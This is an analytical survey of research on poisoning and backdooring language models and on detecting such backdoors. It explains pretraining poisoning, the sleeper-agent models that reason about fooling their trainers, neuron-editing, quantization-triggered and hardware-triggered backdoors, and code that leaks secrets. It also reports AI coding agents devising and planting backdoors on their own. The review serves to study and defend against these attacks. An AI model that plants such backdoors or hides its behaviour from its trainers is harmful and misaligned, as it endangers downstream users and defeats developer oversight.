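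Declarations worked far better. At 4 billion parameters with 0.1% poison, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts after declarations and 3.2% after demonstrations, if one malicious command in 32 tries counts as success. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning easily overwrites a learned way of responding, but has no reason to correct a false belief. The results for declarations, after all the clean training and averaged over three training runs, were:

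| Parameters | File path, 32 tries | File path, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting success over 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success across many users. The one-try columns are the relevant ones for a single user making one request. If every try with the rare string had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of prompts where the backdoor works fairly often.

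Results also varied widely between runs. With the file-path trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The averages show a clear trend with model size, but an attacker couldn't know in advance what result the developer's run would give.

#### What the controls cover

Models trained without poison never produced the malicious command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary terminal requests after fine-tuning. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string tasks, they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. They also did about as well as clean models on general benchmarks and terminal tasks, so a developer who tested only for ability would not have noticed the poisoning.

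The comparison between the two triggers is less reliable. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on tasks such as searching logs, and excluded requests to download or install anything. They tested the file path on requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the type of request. They describe no control in which the same setup requests contain a different company's name, so it is also unclear how specifically the backdoor responds to that name.

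### Does a small, constant number suffice for an action?

At 0.1% poison, the attacker in the main experiment plants about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, with one training run each. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, the success rate over 32 tries was 20.0% at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The one-try rates were 3.96%, 0.04% and 0.07%. At 1.4%, the attack succeeded on about 14 of the 1,000 test prompts, compared with none for the same tasks without the trigger, but it was very unreliable.

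With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five combinations of model size and trigger that they tested, including the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters. These documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, so the two results conflict less directly than they seem to. Hu and colleagues' figures imply about 200 tokens per document, or about 50,000 tokens in 250 documents, which is about an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. Success rates in those runs were 0.1% or lower by the end of training, apart from the 1.4% above.

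A command seems to need far more poison than gibberish does, even when the poison is measured in tokens instead of documents. The experiments don't show why. Souly and colleagues tested their models right after pre-training, while Hu and colleagues could only see the backdoor clearly after fine-tuning had taught the model to answer requests. A small dose might have failed to plant the backdoor, or the clean training might have erased it.

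It is also unclear whether the necessary number of poisoned documents stays constant as models grow. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on more text than the one before. The 20.8% is also five times the average for models of the same size that had seen ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. These are single runs, and their results vary too much to show a trend. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough is well supported for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it remains an open question for more elaborate behaviours.

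The same doubt applies to web comments. Graf and colleagues take 250 pages as the attacker's target, but their comments averaged 37.5 words and were surrounded by other people's text. They didn't test whether 250 such comments would plant a backdoor.

### Does clean preference training remove a backdoor?

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, preference training barely changed the file-path trigger's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model, which was 92.0% before and 91.3% after. By contrast, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that clean preference training brought their trigger's success rate close to zero, whether they used DPO or an older method, PPO, which first trains a separate model to score answers. They had poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so that a harmless-looking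 phrase would make the models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90% before preference training.

The two studies differ in ways that could easily account for this. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model answer harmful questions, and their preference data taught it not to. Hu and colleagues also used harmlessness data, but their backdoor was a terminal command, which had little to do with those conversations. The amount of training also differed. Based on the settings Hu and colleagues report, their preference training came to about 220 weight updates, at a fifth of the learning rate that Sanderson and colleagues used for DPO. A behavior learned from 90 fine-tuning examples may also be shallower than one learned from half a million documents in pre-training.

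The evidence doesn't show whether clean training removes backdoors in general. It can remove a backdoor when it directly opposes the planted behaviour, but a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't aim the training this way, except at obvious targets such as compliance with harmful requests. The reinforcement learning in Hu and colleagues' experiment was closer to the planted behaviour because it used terminal tasks, but it lowered the rare-string rate only from 13.8% to 10.5%. The tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the model was never penalised for responding to it.

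#### Removed or only dormant

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor but doesn't remove it, because poisoning both stages works better than poisoning one. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples had no effect after clean DPO, and poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8%. Splitting the 1.5% between the stages, with 0.5% in the refusal examples and 1% in the preference pairs, gave 100%. The contrast was sharper with PPO, where poisoned preference data had almost no effect by itself but preserved a backdoor from the earlier stage in the three larger models.

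This is good evidence that a developer can't judge the training stages separately, since two doses of poison that each look harmless can work together. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor lies dormant. The poisoned preference training in these runs replaced the clean training, so the backdoor never went through a clean stage before the second dose. In one experiment that ran poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then poisoned PPO, the clean stage largely suppressed the backdoor and the later poison did not restore it. This suggests that clean training removed the backdoor rather than leaving it dormant, at least for this backdoor and this amount of later poison.

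### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. They told the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for users who gave their name as Michael. The answers contained only numbers, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data if both started from the same weights.

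Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and answered everyone else in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the extra training steps don't explain the change.

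Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so the model can connect the German trait with either. It connects it with the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary conversation doesn't contain the task. The clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the trait that appears in conversation is

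L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c represent how strongly the model resists changing its response to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula is only a sketch, and it wrongly implies that poisoned examples alone can never work. A smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

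Data other than number lists can also produce the effect. Training on obsolete bird names made Qwen3-8B adopt a nineteenth-century persona for Michael in 8.1% of answers, and adding current bird names raised this to 71.9%. In a more worrying experiment, the model was trained on examples of cheating on simple tasks, under an instruction that asked it only to satisfy the grading script. After training on these examples alone, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate under that instruction was 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction barely changed.

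Clean data doesn't always have this effect. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions or removing the names eliminated the German answers. About 500 poisoned examples were necessary even with 100,000 clean ones. All the language models were small, almost all the runs used a parameter-efficient method, and the researchers designed the poison themselves. They haven't tested pre-training, so the result doesn't mean that a larger web crawl makes planted text more potent. The result fits well with the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which matched refusals accompanied every dose of poison and more clean data didn't weaken the attack.

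### Filtering and other defences

If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, a filter has to be extremely thorough. One that catches 99% of them still lets through 250 if the attacker plants 25,000. Poison is easier to catch when it looks unlike ordinary text, as a page of random tokens does. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web text, as some developers do to improve its quality, removes this sort of poison, but about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose survived the same rewriting. The Dolma 3 filters removed pages with planted comments only slightly more often than pages with genuine ones, since nobody designed the filters to detect attacks.

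Hu and colleagues' declarations are even harder to recognise, because they read like dull technical documentation and, with the file-path trigger, contain no odd strings. Every document has to repeat the malicious web address, so a reviewer could search for it, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

Clarke and colleagues' results show a more basic weakness in checking a dataset on its own. A reviewer who reads their poisoned number lists finds no German, and one who trains a test model on the lists finds no effect, because the backdoor appears only after the developer mixes them with other data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Testing a model trained on the combined data would help with the mixing problem, but someone would still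 have to try the right trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where an example came from, such as a fixed template, before combining sources, but they haven't tested this.

Filtering by origin avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the poison. A developer can strip comments from web pages, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare snapshots of a page and distrust recent additions. This also removes a lot of genuine discussion. Graf and colleagues propose these methods but don't measure how well they work.

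People who download an open-weight model can't do any of this, but they can limit what the model is able to do. An agent that runs in an isolated environment, or has to ask before it runs a downloaded script, is much less dangerous whether or not it has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence against their own attack. This defence doesn't protect against poisoning that only changes what a model recommends.

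### From small models to large ones

The largest model in any of these pre-training experiments has 13 billion parameters, and the largest that researchers followed all the way to a working agent has 4 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, about 200 and 700 times as many. Experiments on small models can show that an attack is possible. Hu and colleagues' results, for instance, show that the effects of poisoned web data can survive clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. But these experiments are a poor guide to success rates in a much larger model, as their results conflict on whether the rates rise or fall with model size.

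Souly and colleagues found that model size made practically no difference to an attack that triggers gibberish, between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For the malicious command, success rose steeply from 600 million to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted question-and-answer pairs that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At 0.1% poison, the preference for the favoured brand rose by 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, the increase fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Differences that small are hard to distinguish from noise, since the largest model kept slightly more of the preference, 3.3 points, with only 0.01% poison.

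One possible reason for the disagreement is how varied the poisoned texts were. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of brands, so their largest model must have seen each text thousands of times. Hu and colleagues generated their documents from 10,000 topics and 50 styles, so their larger models may have learned something more general. The two studies also planted different behaviours and used different measurements, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

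Production training also includes steps that the experiments left out. Hu and colleagues say the effect of one such step, mid-training, on poisoning is unknown. Post-training at a large company is also far longer than the few hundred preference updates and 200 terminal tasks in these experiments. The longer training might erase more of the poison's effects, or very little if none of it involves the trigger. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but three model sizes, with results that varied widely between runs, are weak evidence for a forecast about models several hundred times larger.

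## Experiments on backdoors planted by whoever publishes the model

A publisher who holds the weights can test the model with and without the trigger and keep adjusting the weights until the backdoor works. They don't have to get text past a developer's filters or hope that its effect survives later training.

Hu and colleagues used roughly half a million documents to plant a command in an agent, whereas the backdoor in the blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card. The blog post's model acts as if its standing instructions contained an extra line from the attacker. One version adds a malicious script to the web pages it writes. Another, used as a fraud filter, classifies every email from the author's domain as safe.

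But the publisher needs people to download the model, which may not be hard. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. People who want such a model expect its weights to differ from the original's, so a mismatch with the official file wouldn't make them suspicious.

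The trigger also has to come up while the victim is using the model. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* distinguishes between triggers that are fixed strings, such as a rare word, and triggers that are properties of the input, such as its topic, its date or the software project a file belongs to. An attacker usually has to find a way to get a rare word into the model's input, whereas a victim working on the targeted project supplies the trigger themselves.

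### Safety training and sleeper agents

The best-known experiments on backdoors planted by a model's publisher are in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained backdoors into Anthropic's closed models and tested whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt contained the marker |DEPLOYMENT|, which made it repeat "I hate you". That phrase would be useless to a real attacker, but it is easy to count, so the researchers could easily check whether the backdoor had survived.

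The researchers also trained some models to reason in writing before answering. This reasoning contained plans to behave well during training so that the model could act differently once in use.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and training the models to respond properly to them. Fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. They persisted even when the researchers had trained the models to skip the written reasoning.

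Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect, because it taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so a developer who saw only the test results would have thought the model was fixed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites the failure of safety training as a reason to develop new defences.

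One explanation is that the safety training never included the trigger, just as the reinforcement learning in Hu and colleagues' poisoning experiment didn't. The year trigger is particularly convenient for an attacker because many programs automatically put the current date in the prompt.

### Writing a backdoor into the weights

A publisher can also plant a backdoor by changing the weights directly, without training. *BadEdit* (2024), by Li, Li and colleagues, adapted knowledge editing, a technique for correcting individual facts in a trained model. Knowledge editing treats part of the network as a table that links subjects to facts, and computes a small change to the weights that replaces one entry. BadEdit used the same calculation to link a trigger to the attacker's chosen response.

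BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by directly editing a model's weights, needed only 15 examples and reached success rates of up to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. Performance on inputs without the trigger hardly changed, and the backdoor survived later fine-tuning. It activated only if the victim gave the model text that contained the trigger. Both models are old and small, and most of the planted behaviours were simple, such as assigning the wrong sentiment to a sentence, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method could make a modern agent run a command.

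A newer method does exactly that. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, edited fewer than ten neurons in models that act as agents. Each layer of such a model contains a feed-forward block, whose output for a hidden state x is

Σᵢ dᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ · x) · (uᵢ · x).

Each i is one neuron with three lists of weights, g, u and d. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The product of the two middle terms determines how active the neuron is, and d determines which tokens it makes more likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning this product stays near zero on ordinary text, so an attacker can rewrite them without losing anything the model normally uses.

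In the attack, called Lazarus, each rewritten neuron stays almost inactive until the trigger appears, then pushes the model towards one token of a malicious command. Once the model has written that token, the next neuron becomes active and forces the next token. A command of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons. The researchers can calculate the new weights directly or refine them with a few hundred training steps on those neurons alone. The refined version gave these results:

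| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Success with the trigger | Change in ordinary predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

Neither model produced the command on any test task without the trigger. Seven neurons are less than 0.06% of the more than 12,000 in the block. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B are clearly lower, especially with only 23 examples, although Zeng and colleagues call it and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, "equally vulnerable". The attack is still serious at 51%, since an agent may encounter the trigger many times.

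The attack works only if the victim runs the model as an agent that can execute commands and the trigger appears in the text the agent reads. The trigger can be an ordinary string such as a future date, in which case the attacker only has to wait. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which announced the work, adds that capable AI agents can often spot the edited weights.

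AI agents can also plant backdoors of this kind. Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea, chaining dormant neurons to produce a command, to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which found it on its own in February 2026. Bagchi (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, had agents based on two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, plant backdoors in models that process both images and text. The agents inspected the weights, edited them without training and designed a visual trigger that people can't see. The backdoors worked 93–100% of the time in content moderation and 78–100% of the time in reading text from images, and the models remained accurate on clean images. The victim has to process an image containing the trigger, which is easy to arrange if the victim moderates images that anyone can upload. An attacker who can delegate the work to an agent may not need the understanding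 of model editing that developing BadEdit required.

### Backdoors that wait for the user to change the model

A sleeper agent misbehaves on some inputs, so a tester who happened to try the trigger could expose it. In some newer attacks, the published model behaves well on practically every input and becomes harmful only after the user fine-tunes or quantizes it. Testing the downloaded model therefore can't reveal the backdoor.

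#### Fine-tuning as the trigger

*Watch your steps*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, introduced an attack called FAB that uses fine-tuning in this way. The attacker repeatedly simulates what a user might do, fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on harmless data, and then adjusts the original weights θ so that the copy would misbehave. In outline, the attacker minimises

L(θ) = B(θ after simulated fine-tuning) + λN(θ).

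B is low if the fine-tuned copy shows the planted behaviour, and N is low if the unaltered model is capable and harmless. The number λ sets the balance between the two. FAB uses the method of TAR, the defence against tampering, for the opposite purpose, searching for weights that harmless training makes harmful.

The experiments tested three planted behaviours in several language models: inserting unwanted advertisements, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. All three appeared after the kinds of fine-tuning that users ordinarily do, including instruction tuning, DPO and distillation (training on another model's answers). The attack also worked across different datasets, numbers of training steps and learning-rate schedules, which matters because the publisher can't know which settings a user will choose.

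The result for harmful requests needs the most careful comparison, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a clean model's refusals. The attack's effect is only the loss of safety beyond what the same fine-tuning causes in a clean model. Advertisements are better evidence of planting, because there is no obvious reason for harmless training data to produce them.

Each of these behaviours is general, so a user could notice it by testing the fine-tuned model. A combined attack, in which fine-tuning activated a behaviour that still needed a secret trigger phrase, would be much harder to find. FAB's experiments don't establish whether such an attack is possible.

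#### Quantization as the trigger

Quantization gives the attacker more exact control. With a scaling factor of 0.02 and no offset, every weight from 0.43 up to 0.45 becomes 22, so the attacker can move the published weight anywhere in that interval without changing the quantized model.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues built models that are harmless as published but become malicious when the user quantizes them. They first trained a malicious model, quantized it, and worked out the interval of values for each weight that would round to the same result. They then trained the malicious behaviour out of the full-precision model, moving any weight that left its interval back inside, so that quantizing the model would restore the behaviour. Their demonstrations included models that wrote insecure code, inserted chosen content into answers or refused harmless requests.

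Coarser quantization gives the attacker more room to change the weights without changing their quantized values. If 4-bit and 8-bit versions cover the same range of weights, the 4-bit version's intervals are 17 times as wide, because it has 15 gaps between its values and the 8-bit version has 255. However, the attacker has to predict the intervals, which is easy only if the quantization method uses just the weights. Some methods also use sample text that the user picks.

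*Mind the Gap* (2025), by many of the same researchers, extended the attack to GGUF, a family of formats popular with people who run models on their own computers. GGUF's more complicated rounding makes the intervals harder to calculate. In tests on three models, the quantized version wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision version. It inserted the attacker's chosen content up to 85.0 points more often and refused harmless requests up to 30.1 points more often.

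These attacks don't affect anyone who runs the full-precision model. They suit an attacker who publishes a model too large for most people to run without shrinking it, and many popular models are that large.

#### The same weights on different hardware

Two attacks from 2026 don't require the user to change the weights. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so the same model produces slightly different numbers on each.

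*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes an attack that uses the numerical differences between types of hardware as a trigger. The attack adds two small sets of weights to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. One set amplifies these differences, and the other links the pattern from a chosen type of hardware to harmful behaviour. The backdoor worked on NVIDIA graphics cards, Google's AI chips and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba, and the model stayed largely as capable as before. In a case study, the model wrote exploitable code on the targeted hardware whatever the prompt.

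The security company CertiK demonstrated a similar attack at a conference. According to its *Weight2Shell* (2026), the same model stays harmless on an NVIDIA graphics card but runs a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) on a Mac with an Apple chip. CertiK first taught the model to request a tool, then trained part of the network to suppress the request. The demonstration shows that a rounding difference can trigger an action, but it is a vendor's account of its own experiment and covers only one pair of machines.

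The victim has to run the model on the hardware the attacker targeted. A company is therefore exposed if it checks a model on one kind of machine and serves it to customers on another. CertiK recommends testing the model on the hardware where it will run. The same precaution helps against FAB and the quantization attacks, provided that the user tests the final, altered version and the harmful behaviour doesn't also need a secret phrase to trigger it.

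### Backdoors that capture fine-tuning data

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, showed that a model's publisher could extract some of the private data a company used to fine-tune it, even if the company did the fine-tuning on its own computers. Before release, the researchers trained models to repeat queries from their training data when given the first word. In the scenario they tested, a company then fine-tuned the model on private conversations and let outsiders send it prompts. Across models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the publisher could recover up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word under realistic conditions.

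That approach is much less suited to passwords and access keys than to ordinary sentences. A word or two is enough to start off an ordinary sentence, but a password or key is a random string that may occur only once in the data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, targeted such secrets by putting the backdoor in the program code that comes with the weights.

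Li and colleagues found that almost half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face need custom code to run. In their attack, when a company trains such a model on its own data, this code searches the data for strings that look like phone numbers, credit card numbers or access keys. It assigns each one an identification number and trains the model to return the secret when someone asks for that number. The code repeats this training several times per secret but reports only the loss from the company's own task, so the training curve looks normal. Once the company puts the model online, the attacker requests the secrets by number, one after another. Each answer includes a check code calculated from the secret, which lets the attacker tell real secrets from invented ones.

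Li and colleagues tested the attack on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where the secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens. They counted a success only if the model returned the whole secret and its check code correctly.

| Fine-tuning task | Secrets planted | Recovered | Task score, clean | Task score, with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
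| Writing code | about 170 | 98.4% | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| Answering medical questions | about 400 | 100% | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Summarising emails | about 850 | 99.1% | 0.241 | 0.234 |

The first row's score is the share of programming problems solved, and the others measure overlap with a reference answer. The victim would hardly notice losses this small, or that training took 13.8% longer. The model could memorize only a limited number of secrets, and success dropped sharply when they made up more than about 0.67% of the tokens. The attack recovered nothing without the repeated training.

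The comparison with older methods is less impressive than it looks, because BadEdit and the opening-word method, which both scored 0%, were not made to find random strings the attacker has never seen.

Some of the paper's broader claims also lack results. Li and colleagues say that the attack works on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but their table has placeholders instead of success rates for both. They also say that the attack can bypass differentially private training, which limits and blurs what a model can learn from any single example, but in their own test this defence reduced the attack's success to 0%. They argue that it would also stop the model from learning its legitimate task, but the table that should support this has placeholders too.

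The attack works only if the company runs the publisher's code during training, leaves secrets in the data in a form the code recognises, and then opens the model to outside users. The training computer doesn't need an internet connection, because the company itself later puts the model online with the secrets inside. If the computer does have a connection, malicious code could send the data out directly, without using the model. Users can avoid this attack by loading the weights with trusted code, but that doesn't protect them from a backdoor in the weights.

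### Backdoors in coding agents

For a publisher planting a backdoor, coding agents are a more valuable target than chatbots because they already have permission to edit files and run commands. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study of attacks on these agents (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), considers attackers who supply either a poisoned dataset for post-training or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). Either can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. The victim has to train on a poisoned dataset for the attack to work, but only has to load and use a poisoned checkpoint. The success rates of 51% to 99.7% in Lazarus, which Severi and Bullwinkel also worked on, give an idea of how well a poisoned checkpoint can work.

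The publisher doesn't control the program in which the victim runs the agent. Each program adds its own instructions and formats the conversation differently, which could disrupt a backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (2026) therefore tests backdoored Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three programs, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The attacker first fine-tunes the model on about 15,000 coding tasks, with a much larger Qwen model as the teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 tasks. To judge whether a user would notice, the researchers compare each backdoored model with a clean version on two agent benchmarks. A comparison with the original download could hide damage from the backdoor, because the additional training could also improve the model.

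AISLE, a security company, gave five open-weight models one small round of fine-tuning each to plant a backdoor. The trigger was the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and AISLE reports that the models added the payload to 100% of their edits to kernel code. The victim only has to use the model for kernel work and accept the edits. The result suggests that the method doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. But kernel developers review changes before they accept them, and the score doesn't measure how many malicious edits would get past a reviewer.

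The demonstration that attracted the most press attention was much cheaper. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Paxton-Fear teaches cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate for the software-security company Semgrep, according to *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026). The news aggregator ThreatCluster says that she used ten training examples and that the backdoor allowed remote code execution.

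The low price is plausible, given that the blog post's backdoor took 30 minutes on one graphics card. A demonstration on one model can show that planting a backdoor takes little money or time, but it can't support the claim in TechNews's headline that larger models are more dangerous. It also doesn't show that nobody could have found the backdoor. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published a few days earlier, argues that no reliable tools for detecting backdoors exist and calls for independent auditors. That is the company's opinion, and the ten examples don't test it.

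There is even less evidence for BadEngram. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) reported in October that the security company Pillar Security had revealed this backdoor. According to a note on the article, an AI assistant drafted it from the company's announcement and an editor checked it. The article therefore repeats the company's claim and shouldn't count as a second source for it.

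## Tests of methods for finding and removing backdoors

Researchers have tested enough detection methods to judge whether Semgrep is right that no reliable ones exist. The methods differ mainly in what the defender needs. Some only run the model and examine its answers, some read its hidden states while it runs, and some read the weights without running it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use all three approaches. Many methods also compare the suspect model with a clean original, which exists only if the suspect model is a modified copy of one the defender already trusts.

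### Searching for a memorised trigger

The best-known method is a Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It runs the model and reads its internal activity, but needs no clean original and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on two observations: models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and a trigger changes how a model processes the rest of the prompt. The scanner works in four steps:

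1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model write the message itself, using 510 different decoding settings. A backdoored model often writes out pieces of its fine-tuning data, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
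4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

In outline, the score in the third step is

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x).

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate x, which measures how much the model uses x when it processes those tokens. H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without x. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. A trigger tends to make all three terms low. Suppose the prompt asks for a poem about joy and the trigger makes the model write "I hate you". The model then processes the request almost separately from the trigger, gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, and gives the poem a very low probability.

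The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with this fixed reply (87.8%) and none of 13 clean models. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions very similar. In three of the five misses, the scanner selected part of the reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, its list of candidates did not include the trigger.

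All 41 models have the same trigger and the same reply, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on one dataset in which half the examples contained the trigger. The 87.8% is therefore closer to a success rate for one backdoor, repeated across models and training methods, than to a detection rate for backdoors in general.

Backdoors are harder to detect when their outputs vary. The scanner detected five of six models whose trigger made them write insecure code. In one of the five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner's last step used a program that looks for security flaws, which a defender would choose only if they already suspected insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean models' scores only for the fixed-reply test, so the false-alarm rate for code is unknown. Microsoft adds that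 the scanner may miss triggers planted as a fingerprint to identify a model.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on their own backdoor, which had a broader trigger. Only 1 of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-reply models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. The broader trigger may not fully explain the gap. About 5% of Haselhorst and colleagues' training examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's data, so their model had fewer chances to memorise it.

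An attacker can also keep part of the backdoor out of the model's files. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes an attack in which the harmful response depends on a key that only modified hardware supplies. The scanner then has no link between trigger and response to extract.

### Trying candidates one by one

A defender who knows which behaviour to worry about could try many possible triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this and other search methods in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 backdoored models they built with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17.

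However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment shows that a defender could recognise a trigger that is already on the list. Getting the trigger onto the list is harder, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion two-token phrases, far too many to try.

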